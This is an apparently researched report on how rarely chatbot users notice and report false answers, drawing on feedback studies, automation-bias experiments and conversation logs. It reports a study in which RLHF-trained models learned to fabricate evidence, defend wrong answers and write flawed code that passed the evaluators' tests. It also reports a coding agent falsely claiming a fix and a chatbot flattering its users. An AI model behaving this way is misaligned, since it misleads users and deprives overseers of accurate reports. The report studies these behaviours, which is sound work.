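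A thumbs-down doesn't reliably predict an unhappy next message. In the ChatGPT sample, a language model sorted each user's next message by whether it expressed satisfaction. After a thumbs-down, the message was about as likely to be labeled satisfied as dissatisfied, partly because the model sorted messages poorly. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, its agreement with human judges was 0.14. Satisfaction is hard for people to judge from a single message too, and the judges' agreement with one another was only 0.20.

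These figures allow a crude estimate of how many complaints about factual errors a company might receive. Suppose users rate 0.6% of answers, as Google's programmers did, and 14% of the ratings are thumbs-downs, as on ChatGPT. If 18.55% of the thumbs-downs concern a factual error, as in WildFeedback's typed messages, a million answers produce about 156 such complaints. The closeness to the 195 in the invented example is a coincidence. With ChatGPT's minimum rating rate of 0.07%, the result is about 18. BlenderBot 3's users filed about 10,400 complaints per million messages under "Nonsensical / Incorrect". Much of that spread comes from how readily people press feedback buttons, although BlenderBot 3 was no doubt also wrong more often than a modern chatbot.

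### A comparison with drug side effects

Doctors and pharmacists have reported suspected side effects of medicines for decades, and researchers have measured how many they fail to report. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a 2006 systematic review by Hazell and Shakir that found under-reporting rates as high as 94%. The rates came from comparing the number of reactions people reported voluntarily with the number found by monitoring in hospitals or general practices. At a rate of 94%, only six reactions in a hundred reach the reporting system, and a health agency would have to multiply its reports by about 17 to get the true number.

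Applying that multiplier to chatbots would be a mistake, because the resemblance to BlenderBot 3's 6% is a coincidence and reporting rates vary widely even among serious drug reactions. In Canada, doctors and others reported only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had their reactions reported. Estimating the total number of cases would mean multiplying reports by 25 at the first rate and by 1.4 at the second.

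Drug reaction reports and thumbs-downs also go missing for different reasons. A patient with a severe rash and the doctor both know that something is wrong, but according to *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, even a reaction that staff recognise at the bedside may never reach the national system. A chatbot user who is given an invented quotation may not notice anything wrong. However, a thumbs-down takes only a second, while a drug report requires a form. In *Adverse drug reaction reporting by community pharmacists in the Greater Accra Region*, about two-thirds of 210 pharmacists in Ghana thought that a shortage of forms contributed to under-reporting, and 43% mentioned workload and lack of time. These were opinions about causes, not measurements, but a button under every answer ought to remove most of both problems.

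Other obstacles would remain. Of the same pharmacists, 31% mentioned a lack of confidence in the reporting system, and chatbot users who never hear back have similar reason to doubt theirs. Another 26% mentioned uncertainty about whether the drug had caused the reaction. Similarly, a chatbot user may suspect that an answer is wrong but have no easy way to check.

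## Whether users notice false answers they cannot check

People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they are least able to recognise false answers on the subjects where they most need help. For example, someone who asks how many countries the Danube flows through probably doesn't know, and if the chatbot wrongly answers "twelve", they have nothing to compare the number with. A geographer would spot the mistake at once but has little reason to ask.

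Users are more likely to notice false answers when they hand over work they could have done themselves. A manager who asks for a summary of a meeting she attended can tell if the chatbot has invented a decision. The noticing rate, *n* in the reporting model, therefore depends on who is asking and why, as well as on the chatbot.

### Self-revealing, delayed and silent errors

A *self-revealing* error is one that users notice almost immediately, without deliberately checking. For example, a programmer runs the chatbot's code and it crashes, a user follows a link to a page that doesn't exist, or a chatbot congratulates someone on a job she left three years ago.

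Users discover a *delayed* error later, when something outside the conversation reveals it. A traveller who gets wrong visa advice may find out at the airport.

A *silent* error is never discovered, but it can still be expensive. If a chatbot wrongly tells a man that he doesn't qualify for a benefit, he may never apply or learn what he lost.

Whether an error is silent, delayed or self-revealing depends on the reader as well as the statement. If a chatbot says the Danube flows through twelve countries, the error is silent for someone who was just curious and delayed for a pupil whose teacher corrects the homework. If the chatbot then lists only ten countries, the error is self-revealing for anyone who counts them.

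Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of false answers are self-revealing, 20% are delayed and 70% are silent. Users would eventually notice 30% of the false answers, but only 10% while they still had the conversation open, and few people are likely to go back to last week's conversation to press thumbs-down. The share of false answers that users notice in the first few minutes therefore matters more for flags than the share they notice eventually.

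### Judging answers on sight

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 language models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, including two versions of GPT-4 from 2023. They also asked people to mark models' answers as correct, incorrect or evasive, or to say they were unsure. They recruited these participants, most of whom were not experts, through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The questions covered sums, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as shortening a schedule.

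The researchers looked for a range of difficulty in which people rarely accepted a wrong answer. They found one only for easy sums and for anagrams, where the range was wider. Both are usually simple to check.

Some questions are hard to answer but easy to check. Few people can unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg", but once a chatbot suggests "acknowledgements", anyone can compare the letters. Another question was to name the largest city less than 98 km from Altea, in Spain. Someone who doesn't know that coast would find "Valencia" and "Alicante" equally believable and need a map to choose between them.

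Participants could often tell that a question was hard. But they weren't more likely to reject answers to hard questions, even though the models got more of those wrong. According to Futurism, participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of answers. That range isn't a direct measure of how often they missed false answers, because the misjudgments may include true answers that they rejected.

Zhou and colleagues found that early models often responded with text that didn't answer the question, which most users would notice. Later models gave plausible wrong answers instead, and GPT-4 hardly ever avoided a question, so users probably noticed a smaller share of the errors. Some newer models decline more often. For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined far more questions than the older o4-mini. The researchers left out models that use outside tools or extended reasoning, which the leading chatbots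 now use.

### Likes and dislikes for invented answers

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) measured how many deliberately generated hallucinations people caught. They had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5-Turbo, write three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions: a genuine one, one with a subtle fabrication (a "minor" hallucination) and one with a glaring fabrication (a "major" one). In one set, the correct colour was white, which the minor version changed to a "pale violet hue" and the major version to "a brilliant shade of neon green".

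In January 2024, 419 US adults each saw 18 answers, six of each type. They could like, dislike or share each answer, and then they rated its accuracy on a five-point scale. For about half of them, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

Without the warning, participants rated 25% of minor hallucinations and 48% of major ones as inaccurate. With it, they rated 32% and 57% as inaccurate, and their ratings of genuine answers barely changed. Someone rating at random would have marked 40% as inaccurate, because two of the five points on the scale counted as "inaccurate". Participants did worse than that on minor hallucinations because many found them believable or weren't sure.

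The averages for the two groups together were:

| Type of answer | Judged correctly | Liked | Disliked | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 72% | 71% | 10% | 15% |
| Minor hallucination | 29% | 52% | 28% | 12% |
| Major hallucination | 53% | 34% | 48% | 11% |

Participants liked minor hallucinations almost twice as often as they disliked them. If real users behave similarly, a subtly false answer is more likely to get a thumbs-up than a thumbs-down.

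The table also shows roughly how well dislikes separate false answers from true ones. Participants disliked minor hallucinations 2.7 times as often as genuine answers, and major ones 4.6 times as often. In the invented example of a million answers, users disbelieved false answers 20 times as often as true ones, which now looks too high. If 5% of a chatbot's answers were false and users disliked them in the proportions measured in the study, only 12% to 20% of the disliked answers would be false. These percentages may be too low, because a menu of reasons might filter out some dislikes unrelated to accuracy, and because two-thirds of the answers in the study were false, which could have made participants suspicious of the genuine ones.

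Ordinary users might well notice less than these participants did. The researchers asked about accuracy after every answer, so participants expected the question from the second answer on. The researchers also avoided obscure subjects, so the topics were fairly familiar. On the other hand, participants spent about 13 minutes on 18 answers, or 43 seconds each, which left little time to look anything up. Someone with a personal stake in the answer might take longer.

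The warning raised dislikes from 27% to 31% of all answers but had no significant effect on likes or shares. A company that added a warning could therefore receive more dislikes without any change in its chatbot. The increase would probably be much smaller than in this study, because far fewer of the chatbot's answers would be false.

### Acting on a wrong answer

Rating an answer in a survey is different from relying on it to make a decision. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues had 90 Americans choose vehicles for an imaginary delivery business. For each of five pairs of SUVs, participants had to pick the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used a traditional search engine, and the others used a search tool that ran on GPT-3.5 and answered in sentences.

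The last pair was chosen to mislead users. It included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the GPT-3.5 tool tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. This made the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one.

On the first four pairs, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time. On the last pair, 93% of the people with the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the GPT-3.5 tool. That 47% had worded their questions differently and received correct figures, so they hadn't caught the error either.

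The 27 people who chose wrongly had all received a wrong answer, and none asked again about the figure, although it was oddly small for a large SUV. The observed noticing rate was therefore zero, but in a sample this small the true rate could be as high as about 10%. The two groups also rated their tools as similarly reliable, so a survey at the end of the session would not have revealed the problem.

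Participants received $4 whether or not they chose well, so double-checking took time without earning them more. Someone spending their own money on a car would presumably be more careful.

In a second experiment, with 120 people, the researchers tried to draw attention to doubtful figures. They used the older GPT-3 because it provided the probability it had assigned to each number it generated. One group saw numbers with a probability of 50% or less highlighted in red, another also saw the more probable numbers highlighted in green, and a third saw plain text. On the misleading comparison, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% with red highlights and 58% with red and green.

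Most of the improvement came from people asking follow-up questions. Among participants whose first question covered the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with highlights asked a useful follow-up, compared with 2 of 19 without.

The experiment was close to a best case for highlighting, yet more than 40% of people with highlights chose the wrong vehicle. The researchers had given the tool correct measurements for everything except the first question about the last pair, where they expected the model to assign low probabilities to its errors. In ordinary use, a model may assign a high probability to a false number, which would then get no warning or even a reassuring green highlight.

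Both experiments took place in spring 2023, according to the conference version of the work, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). Chatbots have improved greatly since then, but making fewer errors doesn't mean that users notice a larger share of them. The remaining errors may be subtler, and users who rarely encounter an error may stop looking for them. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the possibility that people will stop fact-checking altogether if AI is right often enough. This is speculation, though it fits the SUV experiment, where the tool had usually been right on the four pairs before the trap.

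### Clicking through to the source

Many AI-written answers now include links that users could follow to check them, but users seldom click. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. Google shows an AI-written summary above the results of some searches, and TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* reports that 12,593 of 68,879 searches, or about 18%, had one.

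The Decoder reports that people clicked a source link inside the summary in 1% of searches that showed one. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those searches, compared with 15% of searches without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of searches with a summary, compared with 16% of those without.

These figures don't measure checking directly. Some people who click want further reading, and some who don't click may check the answer elsewhere or already know enough to judge it. Searches that produce a summary may also differ from those that don't. But even if every click on a source or an ordinary result was an attempt to check the summary, people tried to check it from the results page in fewer than one in ten searches.

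People surveyed about how often they check answers could easily overstate it, as they may overstate how often they give feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents reported using the thumbs buttons far more often than logs from other chatbots would suggest.

### Trust in GOV.UK Chat

Where an answer appears can also affect whether people doubt it. The UK's Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions from the pages of the government's website, and invited 1,000 people to an early pilot that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. Experts who assessed a sample of the answers found them less accurate than the site requires, and the team saw a few hallucinations. Yet some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of inaccuracy because they trusted the GOV.UK brand, the Government Digital Service reported in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024).

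The team didn't say how many users felt this way, but the users' reasoning was sensible. GOV.UK's published pages are reliable, and a chatbot that draws on them might seem equally reliable. The designers responded by making the chatbot look different from the rest of the site. They gave it an avatar, an "experimental" label and an emoji in its welcome message (Government Digital Service, 2024). In the later app version, one of three introductory messages encourages users to double-check answers.

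Two public pilots followed, one on the web with 10,136 users and one in the GOV.UK app with 641. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and the latest version runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Assessors often marked an answer inaccurate for covering only part of the question, so the remaining 10% are not all hallucinations. Users expected warnings about accuracy and liked features that made it easy to check answers at the source. Liking these features is weaker evidence of checking than using them would be, especially given how rarely Google's users click on links.

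User satisfaction hardly changed. Just under 65% of 157 people surveyed after the early pilot were satisfied, compared with 64% in a later survey of app users. The later survey had only 45 responses, so its figure could easily be off by 14 percentage points. Delays may also have offset some of the benefit of better answers, since answers took 10.7 seconds on average and satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster ones. Still, the satisfaction scores alone would have given a company little sign that accuracy had improved.

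### Repeat users and experts

Most of these experiments gave ordinary people a few minutes with unfamiliar questions. People who use chatbots regularly might do better, because a student who has cited a nonexistent book has good reason to check the next reading list. Regular users could also learn which subjects a chatbot handles badly. Zhou and colleagues found that models made more mistakes on questions that people considered hard, so a user's sense of difficulty is a useful guide.

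A question's difficulty is an incomplete guide to whether the answer is reliable, because the models also failed on some easy questions. Someone who has watched a chatbot add 50-digit numbers correctly has little reason to doubt its answer to 3,913 plus 92. People can learn to check less after repeated correct answers, and they don't learn from errors they fail to notice, because those answers also look correct.

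Error reports from subject experts are stronger evidence. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a group of UK tax specialists, tested GOV.UK Chat after its launch in 2026. LITRG found lower accuracy on tax questions than the official figure of 90%, though its sample was much smaller. It also caught an error that a layperson could easily miss. One answer opened with a misleading line and only later advised the user to check whether their income was over the relevant threshold, so a reader who stopped after the first line could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

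The specialists knew tax law and were looking for mistakes. Experts who are busy or trust the tool may be less alert, and people sometimes accept wrong advice even on matters they can judge well. None of the three experiments compared experts with novices in the experts' own field. More than half of the participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues reported high computer expertise, but that would hardly help them judge an answer about health or law.

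Experts also can't flag answers they never see. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) predicts that advisers will encounter the chatbot through clients who ask AI their tax questions. An adviser may recognise a client's mistake immediately, but the answer that caused it and any button for reporting it are on the client's phone.

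## Automation bias and confidently worded errors

An adviser who did see the client's phone might still fail to catch the mistake. People often accept a machine's output even when they know enough to reject it or could easily check it, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. It could lower the noticing rate even among experts, whose error reports are otherwise the most reliable.

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated hiring advice, quotes the formal definition of automation bias from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to *omission errors*, where someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and *commission errors*, where someone follows the machine's wrong advice.

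Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot to list the risks in a contract she has in front of her. If the chatbot leaves out a penalty clause and she doesn't look for it, she makes an omission error. If it invents a clause and she warns her client about it, she makes a commission error. Only the invented clause is a hallucination, so commission errors matter more here. But omission errors can matter when a chatbot sometimes warns about doubtful answers, because users may take the lack of a warning to mean an answer is safe.

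Automation bias differs from ignorance in that the person would have answered correctly without the machine. A geographer who would have said that the Danube flows through ten countries shows automation bias if she approves a chatbot-written quiz that says twelve. Someone who believes the same quiz because he has no idea of the number is ignorant. Researchers can separate the two by measuring how well people do without the machine. If people do worse with wrong advice than with no advice, at least some of them had the knowledge and didn't use it.

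Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, where pilots monitor automatic systems while doing other things. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, concludes that the bias affects novices and experts, and teams as well as individuals. People are especially likely to monitor a machine poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and practice alone doesn't prevent this. Many people use chatbots at work under similar conditions.

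### Doctors and wrong suggestions

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and sorted them into the standard categories for breast images. Beside each mammogram they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

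| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't include mammograms read without a suggestion, so some of the gap may come from correct suggestions improving their scores. The suggestions were also staged, so the results don't apply directly to a real product in a clinic.

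Doctors make similar mistakes with real tools, though perhaps less often. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that computers misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

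Both of those machines produced a short label rather than a paragraph of explanation. For chatbots, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors who used a language model for diagnosis showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. It is plausible that fluent, confident text misleads people more than a label does, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

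### Following a faulty assistant

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles and access to a chatbot that they had set up to sometimes give wrong answers. The puzzles came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

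In the first of three experiments, 121 people solved seven puzzles on their own, and another 238 could consult GPT-4o in the same window. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. These participants could ask it as many questions as they liked, ignore it or reject its advice.

People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% of the puzzles it answered correctly and 31.5% of those it answered incorrectly. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its advice 79.8% of the time.

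The 79.8% figure exaggerates automation bias, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one many people would have given anyway. The fall in success rate from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. Participants consulted the chatbot on only about 53% of the puzzles it got wrong. If they did as well as usual on the rest, its advice must have cut their success rate by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where they asked, which means many people who could have found the right answer accepted a wrong one.

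The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those who didn't, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, and they were about equally confident whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong. A company would therefore learn almost nothing about its chatbot's errors by asking such users how confident they felt.

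Rejecting the chatbot's advice is probably the closest thing in these experiments to noticing a false answer. In the first experiment, participants rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers and 7.3% of the right ones, making them 2.8 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. That is close to what Nahar and colleagues found for dislikes of subtle hallucinations.

Participants adopted the chatbot's wrong answers more often under time pressure. Shaw and Nave pooled all the cases in which participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Participants adopted the wrong answer in 73.2% of them, rejected it and solved the puzzle in 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%. With a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle, they adopted the wrong answer in 80% and solved the puzzle in 6.2%.

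The work is a preprint from January 2026, and trick questions are an unusual use of a chatbot. An assistant that is wrong half the time is also much less reliable than today's leading chatbots, at least on puzzles like these. A more reliable assistant would mislead people less often, unless they also checked its answers less.

### How sure an answer sounds

A chatbot's wording can affect whether people believe it, whether or not it is right. A language model assigns a probability to each answer it might give, and this probability is a fairly good guide to whether the answer is correct. Users don't normally see the probability, so they have to judge from the text, which may sound equally sure about everything.

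Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge whether a language model's answer is right. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answer and, in most cases, an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

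The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would achieve 50%. The models' own probabilities achieved 75% to 78%, but the estimates of participants who read the models' usual explanations achieved only 59% to 60%. The explanations therefore gave readers very little of the available information about which answers were doubtful.

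Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered only 55% and 50% of these questions correctly, so anyone who expected a chatbot to do as well as usual would overestimate its accuracy.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging whether answers were correct. In a second set of tests, GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while responses with no explanation gave only an answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Confidence rose with length across all three models. Participants were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (54%) than with no explanation (57%). Length may therefore raise both the response-level error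 rate and users' confidence.

Most of these participants didn't know enough to answer the multiple-choice questions, and the researchers told those who saw trivia questions not to look anything up. The experiment therefore shows how wording affects people who can't check the answers, rather than automation bias in the strict sense.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied people who could check. They had several language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Paid crowdworkers then looked for errors, with instructions to use Wikipedia or Google to check facts. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates:

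| Instruction to the model | Outputs in which crowdworkers found a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative outputs had about twice as many factual errors as the cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported less than a third as many errors in them. This is the same pattern as in the earlier invented example, where a chatbot's new version made more errors and received fewer reports, but with real text and readers.

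Dividing the crowdworkers' figures by the researchers' gives a rough noticing rate of 57% for cautious text and 9% for authoritative text. The true rates could be lower, because some of the crowdworkers' reports may have been false alarms. The researchers divided the 300 outputs among five styles, so each of their error rates could also easily be off by about 10 percentage points. Some of the rise in real errors occurred because the cautious outputs tended to be shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

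The crowdworkers earned 60 pence for checking each pair of outputs for several kinds of fault. Their median pay was over £13 an hour, which suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. Chatbot users, who aren't paid to check answers, may spend even less time doing so.

Crowdworkers reported about the same number of factual errors whether the language was simple or complicated, so the effect seems to come from how confident the text sounds.

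### Whether ratings reward falsehood

If people rate confident falsehoods highly, training a chatbot on their ratings could make such errors more common. Many developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

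In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training on human feedback affects people's ability to spot a model's errors. They trained a small version of Meta's Llama 2 to answer questions about long passages by picking one of two options and arguing for it. They trained one version on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users enter their own questions and choose the better of two models' answers. These votes are fairly similar to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because ordinary users cast them using whatever criteria they like.

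The researchers then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each had three minutes to decide which option was correct, with the passage in front of them, and earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

After the model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, people approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. A second version, trained on other people's judgments of similar arguments, produced nearly the same result.

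The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented evidence or selected it misleadingly, and made consistent arguments for false conclusions. In a separate programming experiment, the model learned to write flawed programs that passed all the tests evaluators wrote. The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs, so they used an automatic reward that only imitated human judgment.

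These models were small and often failed their tasks. The researchers rewarded them for winning approval rather than for being right, and a company that also rewarded verified accuracy might get a different result. Still, it took no unusual training method or intention to deceive for the models to exploit weaknesses in people's votes.

In the study by Nahar and colleagues, people liked genuine answers more often than hallucinations, so accuracy still helped ratings. But other qualities can matter more. Hosking and colleagues compared crowdworkers' overall scores with the faults that other crowdworkers had found in the same outputs. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A chatbot that says "I don't know" when it should may therefore get worse ratings than one that guesses.

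Scores also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers couldn't tell which caused which, since good answers may sound more assertive. They also found that a version of Llama 2 trained with RLHF sounded more assertive than other models whose outputs got similar scores, but they call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways.

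Users sometimes object when a chatbot flatters them, as they did when ChatGPT began to do so in April 2025. Anyone could recognise that flattery just by reading it, whereas recognising a false date in a well-written paragraph requires knowledge of the subject or a search.

### From acceptance to missing complaints

Users may under-report confident falsehoods. The argument is that confident wording makes people less likely to notice that an answer is false, and that people who don't notice an error don't report it. The experiments tested the first claim fairly directly, especially the comparison of cautious and authoritative text.

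The second step is partly an inference. People can't knowingly report an error they haven't noticed, but those who do notice a confident error may be more likely to report it, because it may well anger them more than a cautious guess would. In the reporting model, confident wording would then lower *n* but raise *p*. None of these experiments measured how wording affects *p*, because they recorded what people accepted or marked as wrong when asked, not whether they would complain unprompted.

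The more *n* falls, the more *p* would have to rise to cancel it out. With the noticing rates implied by Hosking and colleagues, people who noticed an authoritative error would have to be about six times as likely to report it as people who noticed a cautious one, which seems unlikely. With the smaller fall that Wen and colleagues measured, they would have to be only 1.8 times as likely, which is easier to believe.

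If the reporting rate stayed the same, the fall that Wen and colleagues measured would cut correct flags by 44%, from 100 to 56 per million answers in the invented example. The share of false answers could then rise by nearly 80% before the company received more than 100 correct flags per million answers.

This applies mainly to errors that users have to look for. Users will probably notice self-revealing errors however confident the chatbot sounds, so confident wording is likely to skew the flags further towards self-revealing errors.

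### Hedges, warnings and incentives

The same experiments suggest ways to make users more alert. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted answers that began "I am not sure" less than those that began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's own probability, the researchers kept only the responses where the two agreed. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

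Matching the wording didn't help participants choose better answers. Across the multiple-choice tests, when participants rejected the model's answer, their own choice was right only 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. This matters less for flags, because a user can report a suspicious answer without knowing the correct one. But the rejected answers were often correct, so many of those reports would be false alarms.

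The evidence on warning people about automation bias is mixed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Yet *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, cites a flight-simulator study in which people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. In another study, making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias. Adding a second crew member didn't help. These findings are compatible if instructions and responsibility reduce the bias without removing it.

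In the third experiment by Shaw and Nave, money and feedback made participants much more likely to reject the chatbot's wrong answers. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42.3% of them, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. They were more than five times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, while the control group was only 1.6 times as likely.

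Chatbot users often have more at stake than 20 cents, but they rarely learn straight away whether an answer was right. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it doesn't show the effect of payment alone.

More cautious wording could also change what users consider worth reporting. Someone who reads "I'm not sure, but I think the Danube flows through twelve countries" has more reason to check the number, but less reason to complain after learning that it is ten.

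## Corrections that users type into the conversation

Many users who notice a false answer just reply to it. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces a chat in which ChatGPT told a student that the mean of some scores was 11. The student typed "isnt it 12.167?", ChatGPT apologised and agreed, and the student moved on to the next question. The chat gave the company a record of both the false answer and the right one.

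Searching transcripts for user corrections is difficult because users complain in the chat about many things besides false statements, and users who dispute an answer are sometimes wrong.

### How researchers find corrections

The simplest method is a keyword search. *PersonaForge* (2026), a paper on simulating the users of AI agents, examines real sessions and counts one as containing a correction if any message after the first includes an expression such as "wrong", "mistake", "try again" or "fix". It attributes the correction to hallucination if the message includes a cue such as "made up", "not real" or "source?". This search is easy to run, but it would count a user who types "now fix the spelling in my essay" as correcting the chatbot and would miss the student who typed "isnt it 12.167?".

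A language model can do better by reading the whole conversation and labeling each of the user's messages. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, introduced the set of labels that later studies adopted, adapting it from earlier work by Petrak and colleagues. One of the researchers also read 300 conversations, set aside those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 pieces of feedback in the remaining 223. The examples below are invented:

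| Label | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "I meant the river, not the waltz" | 37 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, it's ten countries" | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Praises the answer | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

A sixth label, "no feedback", covers everything else, such as a new question.

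The two labels for pointing out an error come closest to an error report. They cover 31 of the 101 cases, but they also include complaints unrelated to factual accuracy. The researchers' example of an error with a correction begins "No, I wanted", which someone might type after asking for a poem and getting an essay. In WildFeedback's data, too, factual errors accounted for less than a fifth of the dissatisfaction users expressed.

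Some reports of false statements probably end up under other labels. The student's "isnt it 12.167?" is a correction phrased as a question, so a labeler could easily file it under clarification. The same researchers also used that label mainly for users asking for something missing from the answer in 2024, but by 2026 they defined it as expressing doubt or asking the chatbot to verify its output, so "clarification" counts from the two years aren't comparable.

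Users of programming tools write some unusually clear reports. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, sorts users' objections into corrections, rejections and failure reports. In one failure report, the agent had announced a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken. The agent's statement was false, but the user had evidence of this only because the failure was visible.

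### WildChat and LMSYS

Most of this research uses two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M (LMSYS) and WildChat. LMSYS contains a million conversations that people had with 25 language models on Chatbot Arena, mostly to compare the models. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that they brought longer and more realistic tasks than LMSYS users did.

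Both collections consist mostly of conversations between volunteers and older models. Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, produced the answers in 54% of the LMSYS conversations, and the WildChat answers that Liu and colleagues studied came from 2023 versions of GPT. A larger release of WildChat runs to July 2025. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses 1,821 conversations selected from that release, but nearly half of them are from 2023.

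The volunteers may also notice more errors than ordinary users do. Someone who wants to test a chatbot has good reason to ask questions they already know the answers to. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), one user who was an expert on Italian comics kept challenging a model until it hallucinated. People who know strangers will read their chats may avoid private medical or legal questions, where a false answer could do more harm.

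Praise in these logs is even less reliable as evidence that an answer was accurate. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise models for going along with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules.

### How often users correct chatbots

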